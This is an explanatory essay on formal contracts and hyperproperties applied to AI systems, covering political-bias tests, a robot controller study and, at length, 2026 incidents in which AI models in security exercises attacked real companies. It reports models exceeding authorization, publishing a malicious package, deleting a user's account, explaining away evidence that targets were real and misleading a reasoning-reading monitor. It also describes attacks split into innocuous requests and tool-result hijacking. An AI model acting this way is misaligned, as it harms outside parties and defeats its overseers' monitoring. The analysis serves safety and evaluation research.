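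Another evaluation, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, and has the model argue for and against each. It scores consistency of tone and of help separately, so it can detect a model that helps both sides equally but is warmer toward one.

Models can also treat two sides differently by engaging with only one of them. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% of pairs, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. The bias scores of both Qwen models fell substantially when the analysis excluded pairs with refusals or rejected premises. Much of their measured bias therefore came from whether they engaged with a scenario, and a tester who compared only completed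 analyses would have missed it.

### Requirements on a whole set of behaviors

A requirement to treat two sides alike is a hyperproperty, since it concerns a system's whole set of behaviors. Clarkson and Schneider, who introduced the term, define a hyperproperty H as a set of sets of behaviors, in effect a list of acceptable systems. A system T satisfies H when T ∈ H, whereas it satisfies an ordinary specification P when T ⊆ P. Naumann and Ngo (2019), in *Whither Specifications as Programs*, compare this to a book, which has correct spelling if every sentence does, but can't be judged suspenseful by checking its sentences one at a time.

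Removing behaviors from a system can never make it break an ordinary specification, because every remaining behavior was already allowed, but it can make the system break a hyperproperty. Suppose a service must have a mean response time of at most 1 second over all its runs, and its two possible runs take 0.4 and 1.4 seconds. The mean is 0.9 seconds, so the service complies. If an engineer removes the faster run, the mean rises to 1.4 seconds and the service no longer complies.

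In Naumann and Ngo's example about secrecy, a program has a secret bit and a public bit, and it may set the public bit to 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. It has four possible starting states with two outcomes each, so it has eight behaviors. Someone who sees only the public bit learns nothing about the secret. Removing the four behaviors in which the final public bit differs from the secret bit leaves a program that copies the secret into the public bit, although it does nothing that the original could not do.

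Other hyperproperties survive any removal. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty subset closed if, whenever a system satisfies it, every system with fewer behaviors does too. Whether even-handedness is subset closed depends on how we word it. Consider two rules for political essays:

- *The any-two rule:* any two essays that the model can write in response to mirrored prompts are comparable in quality and tone.
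- *The matching rule:* for every essay that the model can write, it can also write a comparable essay in response to the mirrored prompt.

The any-two rule is subset closed because any two essays left after a removal were both in the original system and are therefore still comparable. The matching rule is not, because a removal can take away an essay's only match.

### A filter that blocks one side

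Suppose a model receives only two prompts, one asking for an essay in favor of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. The model can respond to each with a good essay or a refusal, so it has four possible behaviors. The two essays are comparable. The company then installs a filter that replaces the essay against stricter laws with a refusal.

The filter has removed one behavior and added none, so the filtered product still satisfies every rule about single conversations that the model satisfied. It also satisfies the any-two rule, but only vacuously, because only one essay is left. It breaks the matching rule because the essay in favor no longer has a counterpart.

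A stricter version of the any-two rule would compare all replies and count an essay and a refusal as different treatment. The model in this example breaks the stricter rule even without the filter, because it might write an essay for one side and refuse to write one for the other.

If the model had always written the essay, it would have satisfied all three rules. The filter would have had to replace the blocked essay with a refusal, which the model had never given. The filtered product would have broken the stricter rule, even though that rule is subset closed, because the filter added a behavior.

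| System | Any two essays are comparable | Every essay has a match | Any two replies are comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that may write or refuse either essay | yes | yes | no |
| The same model with the filter | yes, vacuously | no | no |
| Model that always writes the essay | yes | yes | yes |
| The same model with the filter | yes, vacuously | no | no |

Some real filters replace responses in this way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests and, as a safety margin, some requests that are very likely harmless. A less capable model answers the blocked requests. The product can therefore give answers that Fable 5 would not have given, and testing Fable 5 alone provides little information about them. A filter on political topics could work the same way. Anthropic ran its political bias tests of Fable 5.1 without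 the extra safeguards it uses in production, so those tests would not detect the effect of such a filter.

### What single conversations can establish

An auditor who checks conversations one at a time can find violations of a prohibition and, if the records are complete, violations of a duty to help. This method cannot detect when two conversations treat people unequally, because each may be acceptable on its own.

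A rule about single conversations can still imply even-handedness if it is strict enough. When H is subset closed, P implies H exactly when the system that can do everything P allows satisfies H. Every other system that satisfies P is a subset of that one, so it satisfies H too.

For example, suppose P requires every political essay to get the top grade on the five-level scale for compliance. All essays then get the same grade, so P implies no con–pro gap in compliance. If P also accepts the two grades below the top, every essay could pass even if one side's essays consistently scored two levels lower than the other's.

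The most permissive system does not reliably show whether other systems follow the matching rule. In the gun-law example, the most permissive system can write both essays, but the filtered system can write only one. If P includes a duty to help that requires a good essay in response to each prompt, and users can send both prompts, then every system that satisfies P can write both essays. This does not follow when P lets the model choose whether to refuse.

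A single unbalanced pair is enough to refute the any-two rule. Clarkson and Schneider define a wider class of requirements, called k-safety, whose violations a tester can always demonstrate with at most k behaviors. They prove that checking such a requirement on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary requirement on k copies running side by side. Testing with mirrored prompts is an informal version of this method with two copies, since the judge reads both conversations as one record. Unlike a proof, it covers only the pairs the testers tried.

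Some harms take more than two responses to produce. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that stores a secret in k parts and must never output all of them across its runs. Anthropic reports a similar problem with Fable 5.1. The company Trajectory Labs tested the model's security safeguards and reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of them, the testers had split an attack into requests that were individually defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows, so someone checking each request separately would have found nothing to object to. The testers obtained a working exploit in four of those ten, each time with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well alone, so Fable 5.1 may have contributed little.

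No finite number of responses can refute the matching rule, because a model that refuses to write one side's essay a hundred times might still write it on the next attempt. The rule is also too weak for most purposes, since a model satisfies it by writing one side's essay every time and the other's once in a thousand attempts. A limit on the difference between the two sides' refusal rates would be more useful, and testers could estimate that difference from repeated samples. Such a limit is not subset closed either, so testers would need to measure the difference again after anyone adds a filter.

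### Stronger forms of refinement

Ordinary refinement preserves all subset-closed hyperproperties. This is a classic result about compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) extends it to cases where the original and translated programs produce different kinds of records.

Preserving every hyperproperty is much harder. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) show in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* that a compiler must preserve a program's exact set of behaviors to do this. It can't replace a scheduler that chooses freely between tasks with one that follows a fixed order. For a chatbot, the same standard would rule out any filter that blocks something the model could have said. Preserving only hyperliveness, the class of hyperproperties that no finite set of observations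 can refute, is just as hard, because preserving all of this class, which includes the matching rule, is equivalent to preserving every hyperproperty.

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) proposes a less drastic standard for programs whose parts run concurrently and share data. In its example, several parts of a program use the same stack, and a scheduler decides which part runs next. If the stack completes each operation before starting another, no scheduler can make a public variable always match a secret one. A stack that lets operations overlap can refine this one in the ordinary sense and still leak the secret, because a scheduler can pause an operation halfway, wait until the secret is known, and then let the operations finish in an order that copies the secret into the public variable.

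Attiya and Enea's strong observational refinement prevents this. It requires that for every scheduler that runs the program with the new stack, some scheduler produces exactly the same observations with the old one. Any hyperproperty that holds for the old stack under every scheduler then holds for the new one too. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation, which matches each step of the new stack to steps of the old one without depending on later steps. But an implementation that meets the condition may be less efficient, or may not exist.

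For the political essays, this standard would require the model to be even-handed however it uses its freedom to refuse. The model that may refuse either essay would fail, because it could always refuse the essay against stricter gun laws while writing the one for them. The company would discover this problem before installing a filter. To fix it, the company could require the model and any filter to treat mirrored requests alike. The model and filter would then have to work out, from a single conversation, what the mirrored request would be and how the product would respond to it.

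## Security tests in which the stated simulation was real

An assume-guarantee contract places no requirements on a system when its assumption is false. In 2026, several AI models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests because one such assumption, that the test was sealed off from the internet, was false.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret piece of information, the "flag", from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth and analyzed the first three in detail. In all four, Anthropic told Claude in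 the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one of them to enter a security company's live database. In another test, the environment shut down the machine an internal research model was targeting after 24 hours. The model looked for the flag elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company as real. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs, deleting a user's account in one of them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to do so didn't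 work. It later broke into a third party's system.

A company called Irregular built all of these tests, and other developers' models did similar things in its environments. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed three break-ins by Gemini, all in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). OpenAI also disclosed a case.

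### The task as a contract

These tasks can easily be written as contracts, though nobody did so. The assumption A is that every system the model can reach is part of the simulation. The guarantee G is that the model completes the exercise. Anthropic presumably also wanted its models to obey an unconditional rule N, which is to never harm a system outside the exercise.

A was false during the incidents, so the models satisfied the task contract vacuously and would have done so whether they captured the flag, gave up or attacked a stranger. Attacking a stranger violates N, so satisfying the task contract does not imply satisfying N.

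A stricter guarantee would not have helped. If A is true, the model can't reach anything outside the exercise, so it can't break N:

A ⊆ N.

The task contract allows the behaviors in G ∪ ¬A. Those in which A holds are all in N already, so the contract implies N exactly when

¬A ⊆ N,

that is, when the model cannot harm anyone even if the assumption is false. G does not appear in this condition. Anthropic could have made the guarantee as demanding as it liked, and an attack on a real company would still have been within the contract.

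It also follows that every model, however reckless, satisfies N in a properly sealed test. Good results in such tests are joint compliance, and they are weak evidence of what the model would do if the seal failed. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

### How the models read the evidence

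The models had plenty of evidence that A was false. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, in the period when it was trying to settle whether the system was real, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

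Part of this gap is reasonable. The separate copies had not read that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its instructions should need more evidence before it concludes that they are wrong. But Mythos 5 also explained evidence away. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. In one follow-up, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1 to 2% or less when asked why it was proceeding anyway. Mythos 5 was asked the same question in other cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm. It insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of the cases with such an admission, and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

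Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually acknowledged that the company was real but concluded that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched.

### Dropping the assumption

One repair is to drop the assumption A. Deleting A alone would require the model to complete the exercise even against a real company, so the guarantee must also include N. The new contract then trivially implies N.

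This makes the duty fact-based, so compliance depends on whether the system was real, whatever the model knew. If real and simulated systems looked identical, the model would face the same problem as when the shopkeeper and the thief send the same message. In these incidents, however, the evidence distinguished real systems from simulated ones.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how well such a rule would have worked. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, after inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. Without the reminder, it never stopped. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a rule that appeared only in the opening prompt might have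 had little effect by the end.

With the reminder, the model doesn't have to decide whether its surroundings are real, only whether a system is on a list. But the list has to identify systems precisely, because one that gave only the name of Opus 4.7's fictional target could have seemed to include the real company.

### Making the duty depend on the evidence

An evidence-based duty would forbid the model to attack a system if the evidence gives it good reason to think the system is real. A model can always follow this rule, but doing so no longer guarantees N. The same is true of the weaker bridge from a usage policy to a model specification.

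Whether Mythos 5 complied depends on whose reading of the evidence counts. If the model's own reading counts, it complied, provided it believed what it wrote. It would again have satisfied the duty vacuously, but this time the model itself would have controlled whether the condition was true. The duty therefore has to refer to what a fair reader would conclude, and Mythos 5 broke it by that standard.

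It also needs a threshold for stopping. Even a 5% chance that the target is real seems a good enough reason to stop, because the tester would lose one run, while continuing could damage a stranger's business.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that Mythos 5 would often have broken such a duty. Researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, as it had before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

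### Checking and stopping

A third version allows the model to attack a system only after confirming that it belongs to the exercise, and requires it to stop if it can't. This changes the default, since mixed evidence now means that the model has to stop. Let S be this rule and K the claim that the check never approves an outside system. Then

S ∩ K ⊆ N.

K is the weak point because a model that is trying to finish a task is a poor judge of whether it may continue. The internal research model did check, using roughly 50,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to deliberate and run tests, but it concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model decided 75% of the time that the environment was a simulation.

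Asking about permission worked better than asking whether the situation was real, at least for Opus 4.7. The model brought up ownership or authorization unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had authorized the attack and whether the authorization covered a real company's system, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission. Adding a notice to the real site's output that access was not permitted cut the model's rate of engagement with the site from about 69% to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly reading rather than changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

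The duty to stop also requires a way to stop. In another experiment, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the rerun started from a later point, while the model was deliberating about whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 would have quit but couldn't, so this repair also assumes that the exit works.

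The table applies each version to the three incidents that Anthropic analyzed in detail.

| Requirement | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task contract | satisfied vacuously | satisfied vacuously | satisfied vacuously |
| Never harm outside systems | broken | broken | broken |
| Attack only what the model believes is simulated | satisfied, if it was sincere | satisfied | broken |
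| Attack only what a fair reader would think is simulated | broken | probably broken | broken |
| Check first, and stop if unsure | broken | depends on what counts as a check | broken |

The third repair seems the most practical for security tests if the testers maintain the list of permitted systems and a separate program enforces it. K then depends on the testers' care instead of the model's judgment. The unconditional rule is still worth keeping as the standard for judging the outcome.

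### Whether to blame the setup or the models

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic had given the models false information and told them to attack a target. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong. Models from four developers reached real systems in one company's tests, which also suggests a common cause in the setup.

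Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access had been available unintentionally. Its account of the matching company name drew criticism. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward says that Irregular gave three explanations without saying which applied, and that they imply, respectively, a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. Sabin cites a source familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

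By September, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The best evidence against the models is that others behaved differently in the same situation. Anthropic ran nine models for one turn from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always did. But newer models did not do better everywhere, as Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbors.

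Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

Anthropic shares any blame the models deserve, since it trained them. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out that training a mistake.

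The two explanations are compatible. The setup made A false, and the models then violated N. A sealed network would have prevented all of these incidents, but it would not have made Mythos 5 any safer in a job that involves real systems. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google told reporters that it did not consider Gemini's behavior misaligned and that the model had stopped after determining that the companies were real. Anthropic's first assessment was similar, but it abandoned that assessment after six weeks of closer study.

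### Reporting a failed assumption separately

An audit of the task contract would have passed all of these runs unless it reported failed assumptions separately, as Xiao and colleagues' tool, ContrAgent, does. ContrAgent turns the assumption and the guarantee into two automata, simple machines that read the session one action at a time and track whether each condition can still be met. When the session ends, each contract gets one of three values:

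- 1 if the assumption was false;
- 0 if the assumption was true and the agent broke the guarantee;
- e otherwise.

The values are ordered 0 < e < 1. If several contracts apply, the verdict on the environment is their highest value, so a verdict of 1 means that at least one assumption failed. The verdict on the agent is their lowest value, so a verdict of 0 means that the agent broke at least one guarantee. During a session, a contract's value changes to 1 or 0 only when the failure can no longer be repaired.

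Suppose a tester loads two contracts. The task contract assumes that no tool result contains a public internet address and guarantees that the model submits the flag. The scope contract has an assumption that is always true and guarantees that the model connects only to systems on the tester's list.

| Event | Task contract | Scope contract | Environment verdict | Agent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
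| The model connects to a listed system | e | e | e | e |
| A tool result shows a public internet address | 1 | e | 1 | e |
| The model connects to an unlisted system | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The final verdict records both failures. If only the task contract were loaded, both verdicts would be 1, so the report would show the failed assumption but no violation by the agent. Someone still has to write the unconditional rule for the report to show that violation.

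The order of the tests in the verdict rule can also hide a violation. If an agent breaks a contract's guarantee and its assumption fails later in the session, the final value is 1 and the verdict no longer shows the earlier violation, although an investigator would want to know which came first.

ContrAgent can also intervene during a session when either kind of failure occurs. In the example, it would act at the second event, before the model connected to the unlisted system. It can withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but ending the run would be safer here, because withholding the result would hide the model's best evidence that its surroundings were real.

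Enforcing rules outside the model avoids the fading that Anthropic observed with reminders. Xiao and colleagues tested one such system, ContrAgent, on customer service tasks with written procedures. Without any safeguard, the agent avoided forbidden actions in 32% of the relevant tasks and completed 91% of the permitted ones. Putting the procedures in the prompt raised avoidance to 94% but lowered completion to 64%, while ContrAgent achieved 98% and 90%. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden actions, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

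### What a tool-call checker cannot see

ContrAgent can detect a false assumption only if something in the session reveals it. In the example, if a real system's results showed no public address, the task contract would stay at e. The checker also depends on the surrounding software to report events accurately, which a misconfigured test may not do.

Some harm never appears as a forbidden tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which hidden text in a tool result is meant to hijack the agent. Of the successful attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and the rest used calls with legitimate argument values. In the Mythos 5 incident, a checker could have seen the model upload the package but not the fifteen installations, which happened on other people's machines.

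A checker of this kind also can't tell why a model acted, such as whether it missed the evidence or explained it away, so it can't enforce a duty that depends on what the model believes. However, ignoring the model's reasoning has an advantage. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation as grounds for treating the activity as permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%.

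## A robot controller that met its own requirement and broke the system's

In the security tests, a mistake by the testers made the models' assumption false. In a system with several parts, one part can make another's assumption false even while meeting its own requirement.

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) studied this problem with a simulated warehouse robot. A language model had to supply the robot's controller, which decides how fast the robot drives and turns, while the other parts stayed fixed. They gave the model different descriptions of what the controller must do, then checked whether the robot kept a safe distance from a worker.

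### How contracts combine

A company that builds one part of a system and orders another from a supplier needs to know what the two will do together. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines the composition of two contracts as the strictest contract that meets three conditions. The two parts together must satisfy it. In any environment it accepts, the first part and the environment must together meet the second part's assumption, and the second part and the environment must together meet the first part's assumption.

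For contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) with saturated guarantees, the composition has the guarantee

G₁ ∩ G₂

and the assumption

(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The environment has to keep both assumptions true, except in behaviors where a part has broken its own guarantee. Those behaviors cannot occur if both parts satisfy their contracts. So if the first part's guarantee makes the second part's assumption true, the environment doesn't have to ensure that assumption itself.

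*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a tool that computes with contracts, gives an example of two components in series. The first assumes an input of at most 2 and guarantees that its output is no larger than its input. The second makes the same guarantee but assumes an input of at most 1. If the first component receives 1.5 and outputs 1.5, it satisfies its contract, but its output violates the second component's assumption, so the second component's contract no longer limits its output. The composition therefore assumes an input of at most 1, although the first component alone accepts up to 2.

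AI agents that are each safe alone can also be unsafe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, that are each safe on every input. A pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j. So no list of approved agents can identify the safe pairs. It would have to include α₁, which is safe with β₂, and β₁, which is safe with α₂, but α₁ and β₁ are unsafe together.

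### The weakest requirement on a missing part

Suppose every part of a system is fixed except one. Let the system's contract be (A, G) and the combined contract of the fixed parts be (A′, G′), again with saturated guarantees. The quotient is the contract

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)).

The missing part may assume that the system's environment satisfies the system's assumptions and that the fixed parts satisfy their contracts. It must achieve the system's guarantee and keep the fixed parts' assumptions true. This requirement, the quotient, is the weakest one on the missing part that ensures the composition refines the system's contract. Every other requirement that ensures this refines the quotient, so the quotient leaves the designer as much freedom as possible.

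For example, suppose the second component from *Pacti* is fixed and the first is missing. The system must turn any input of up to 2 into a final output of at most 2. An engineer who imagines an ideal second component, which passes on whatever it receives, would require the missing component's output to be at most 2, which we call the mission-only requirement. The quotient also includes the second component's assumption, so it requires an output of at most 1. The final output is then also at most 1, which satisfies the system's contract.

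| Missing component's output | Final output, ideal neighbor | Final output, real neighbor | Mission-only requirement | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | at most 0.8 | met | met |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | anything | met | broken |
| 3 | 3 | anything | broken | broken |

In the second row, the missing component meets the requirement its designer received, yet the system can fail.

The real neighbor might happen to turn 1.5 into 1.5, and the system's guarantee would then hold. The quotient still rules out an output of 1.5, because refinement requires the assumptions of every part to hold. A designer who cared only about the final output in that run could consider this too strict, but a contract doesn't guarantee a component's behavior when its assumptions are violated.

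### What the controller owed its neighbors

The robot had to drive a 12-meter route at no more than 0.5 meters per second and stop at a dock within 90 seconds. It also had to stay at least 0.40 meters away from a worker who crossed its path. The three components that interacted with the controller each depended on an assumption about how fast the controller would turn the robot.

| Fixed part | Assumption about the controller | Guarantee |
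|---|---|---|
| Perception, which locates people | turns at most 0.8 radians (46 degrees) per second while a person is in view | reports are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to a person by at most 0.30 meters |
| Localization, which locates the robot | turns at most 1.0 radian per second in the 2 seconds before a stop | the estimated position is within 0.05 meters when the robot is at rest |
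| Drive, which moves the robot | turns at most 1.0 radian per second | the robot moves as commanded, within stated tolerances |

Perception needs its limit because the camera image and the laser scan don't line up when the robot turns too fast. The mission-only requirement left out all three limits and treated the neighbors' reports as exact and current.

The quotient includes the limits, but a controller can't follow it directly because it refers to the true distance to the worker, which the controller cannot measure. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes the general problem: variables external to the missing component should not appear in the contract a user receives. Damera and colleagues solved it by strengthening the quotient into a requirement on the reported distance, with a margin for everything that could be wrong with the report. The fixed part of the margin is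 0.74 meters, which includes the required 0.40 meters. The rest covers how far the robot and the worker could have moved since the observation. At full speed with a report 0.40 seconds old, the reported distance has to be at least about 1.6 meters.

This derived requirement refines the quotient, so meeting it also ensures that the system meets its requirement. It is stricter than necessary because a report is rarely as late and as wrong as its contract allows.

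### 112 designs and 12 designs

The designer was a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Damera and colleagues gave it the derived requirement, the mission-only requirement or a task in plain language, and returned counterexamples when a design failed its tests. The model never wrote a complete controller that passed. It then chose from a menu of 384 designs, each of which adjusts the commands of the robot's existing route-following program. The results therefore show more about how well the requirements filter designs than about how well a model can write a controller.

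Of the 384 designs, 112 passed the tests for the mission-only requirement. Damera and colleagues rechecked these with the neighbors performing as badly as their contracts allow, and 88 broke the system's requirement while the other 24 were safe. Only 12 designs passed the tests for the derived requirement. All 12 were safe under the same conditions, but the derived requirement excluded at least 12 of those 24 safe designs.

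The model chose safe designs more often than the mission-only requirement alone would suggest. Although 79% of the designs that passed that requirement were unsafe, the model's first choice was safe, and only three of its twenty further choices were unsafe. Damera and colleagues tested the first of these three in the complete simulated robot, alongside the other designs.

| Design | Safe at the neighbors' limits | Ordinary runs without a violation | Runs at a difficult setting without a violation | Closest approach to the worker |
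|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen under the derived requirement | yes | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| First choice, mission-only | yes | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.57 m |
| Unsafe choice, mission-only | no | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Chosen for the plain-language task | yes | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.22 m |
| Written by hand to the letter of the mission-only requirement | no | 0 of 30 | not run | contact in 29 runs |

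The ordinary runs immediately revealed the handwritten controller's flaws but gave no evidence that the unsafe choice was any worse than the safe ones. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and the true rate in ordinary conditions may have been much lower.

To find the failures, Damera and colleagues searched for a difficult setting that the neighbors' contracts still allowed. The estimate of the robot's position was as inaccurate as its contract permitted while the robot was moving, the error in the worker's reported position was close to the maximum, and the worker crossed at 0.6 meters per second. The unsafe design came too close to her in 6 of 22 runs, though it reached the dock in all of them. Because the setting was found by searching for a difficult case, this failure rate does not measure how often the robot would endanger a worker in ordinary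 operation.

The safe design had only four runs at this setting, so the comparison with it is weaker than it looks. A design that failed in 6 of 22 runs would complete four independent runs without a violation about 28% of the time. Distance from the worker is better evidence, because the safe design never came within 1.4 meters.

The plain-language task also led to a safe design. It gave the system's requirement and all the neighbors' limits in words, including the turning limits, and left the designer to work out the margins. Its tests used neighbors that performed at the limits of their contracts. This is only one choice by one model, but it suggests that a designer can do without the formula if it has the facts about the neighbors and tests that reflect them.

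The advantage of computing the requirement is clearer when a neighboring component changes. In a smaller test with 288 designs, Damera and colleagues let perception's reports be 0.80 seconds old instead of 0.40, and the number of safe designs fell from 24 to 12. The quotient admitted exactly the safe designs in both cases, while the number that passed the stricter derived requirement fell from 12 to none. The same 120 designs passed the mission-only requirement both times, because it didn't include the age of the reports. An engineer who had written the limits into a task by hand would have had to notice the change and work out its consequences.

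The derived requirement is only as good as the contracts it comes from. Before testing any designs, Damera and colleagues checked whether the fixed parts kept their guarantees, and had to change four of the stated limits and repair the perception system. In another experiment, they made perception the missing part, and the model wrote code for it that eventually passed its tests. The first full run of that code revealed a case the tests had not covered, a dropped laser scan.

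### A false arrival at the dock

In the 6 violations, all the neighbors satisfied their contracts, and the unsafe design failed because it relied too much on reports that were late or wrong within the limits those contracts allowed. Another controller failed by breaking a neighbor's assumption. It spun at 1.2 radians per second, above the limit that localization assumes before a stop, and then held still before the dock. In every scenario, it passed the mission-only tests but failed the tests for the derived requirement.

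In the complete simulation, localization became less accurate after the spin in all nine runs. The robot stopped 0.26 meters from the dock, more than the permitted 0.10 meters, and reported that it had arrived.

The false position came from localization, but Damera and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller because it had already broken localization's assumption. They count a broken guarantee against a part only if that part's assumption had held until then. This avoids a weakness of ContrAgent's verdicts, in which an assumption that fails late in a session can hide an earlier violation.

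### Why tests with ideal neighbors miss unsafe designs

Engineers often test a part before the rest of the system is ready, using simple stand-ins for the missing parts. Damera and colleagues prove that if the stand-ins are ideal, no number of tests can reliably distinguish safe designs from unsafe ones.

Let I be the set of behaviors in which the environment meets the system's assumptions and every neighbor is ideal. Tests that use ideal stand-ins for the neighbors produce only behaviors in I, so they give the same result for any two designs that behave the same way in I.

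Now take a safe design M and compare it with

M ∪ ¬I,

a design that does the same as M when the neighbors are ideal and could do anything when they are not. The two designs have exactly the same behaviors in I, so the tests cannot tell them apart, whatever they check. But the second design can break the system's requirement as soon as a neighbor is less than ideal. The proof needs at least one behavior in which this happens while the environment and the neighbors all satisfy their contracts. In the earlier example, the missing component outputs 1.5 and its neighbor turns that into 5.

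The theorem shows only that at least one unsafe design always passes, and it may be impossible to build a controller that behaves like M ∪ ¬I. The 88 unsafe designs on the menu and the spinning controller are more practical evidence because they are real programs that passed.

Testers can check a part's obligations to its neighbors directly. This would have caught the spinning controller even with ideal stand-ins, because turning speed is part of the controller's own output. Testers can also make the stand-ins perform as badly as the neighbors' contracts allow, which exposes designs that work only when the neighbors do better than that. The tests for the derived requirement did both.

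### Stand-ins in software tests

Programmers call such stand-ins mocks. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that charges a bank card and tries again if the bank doesn't respond. A mock bank fails to respond to the first request and approves the second. A faulty version of the program sends a third request after the approval, but still reports the payment as successful. Both versions pass a test that checks only the result, but the faulty one fails if the test also checks that the bank received exactly two requests. Like the turning limits, this extra check concerns how the program affects another component rather than whether it achieves its own goal.

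AI models increasingly write these tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025 and found that changes by coding agents were more likely to add mocks than other changes. Ning and colleagues gave six language models and three coding agents 165 tasks that involved writing mocks and the accompanying checks. The coding agents wrote more tests that ran successfully than the language models alone, but their mocks were no more faithful to the reference behavior. So a passing test may show only that the program works with the model's invented version of another component.

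### Constraints that a model call needs

A program that acts on a language model's reply depends on assumptions about that reply, for example that the model selected a tool the program offered. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, whose ranking of safeguards came up earlier, mainly studies whether programs enforce these assumptions. It covers 496 places in the code of 40 open-source agents where the agent calls a model.

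The study identified the constraints a call needs separately from those the code enforces. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve, without mentioning how the code did it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to list the constraints the call needed. A third listed the constraints in the code without seeing the second agent's list, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every step, in full or on a sample.

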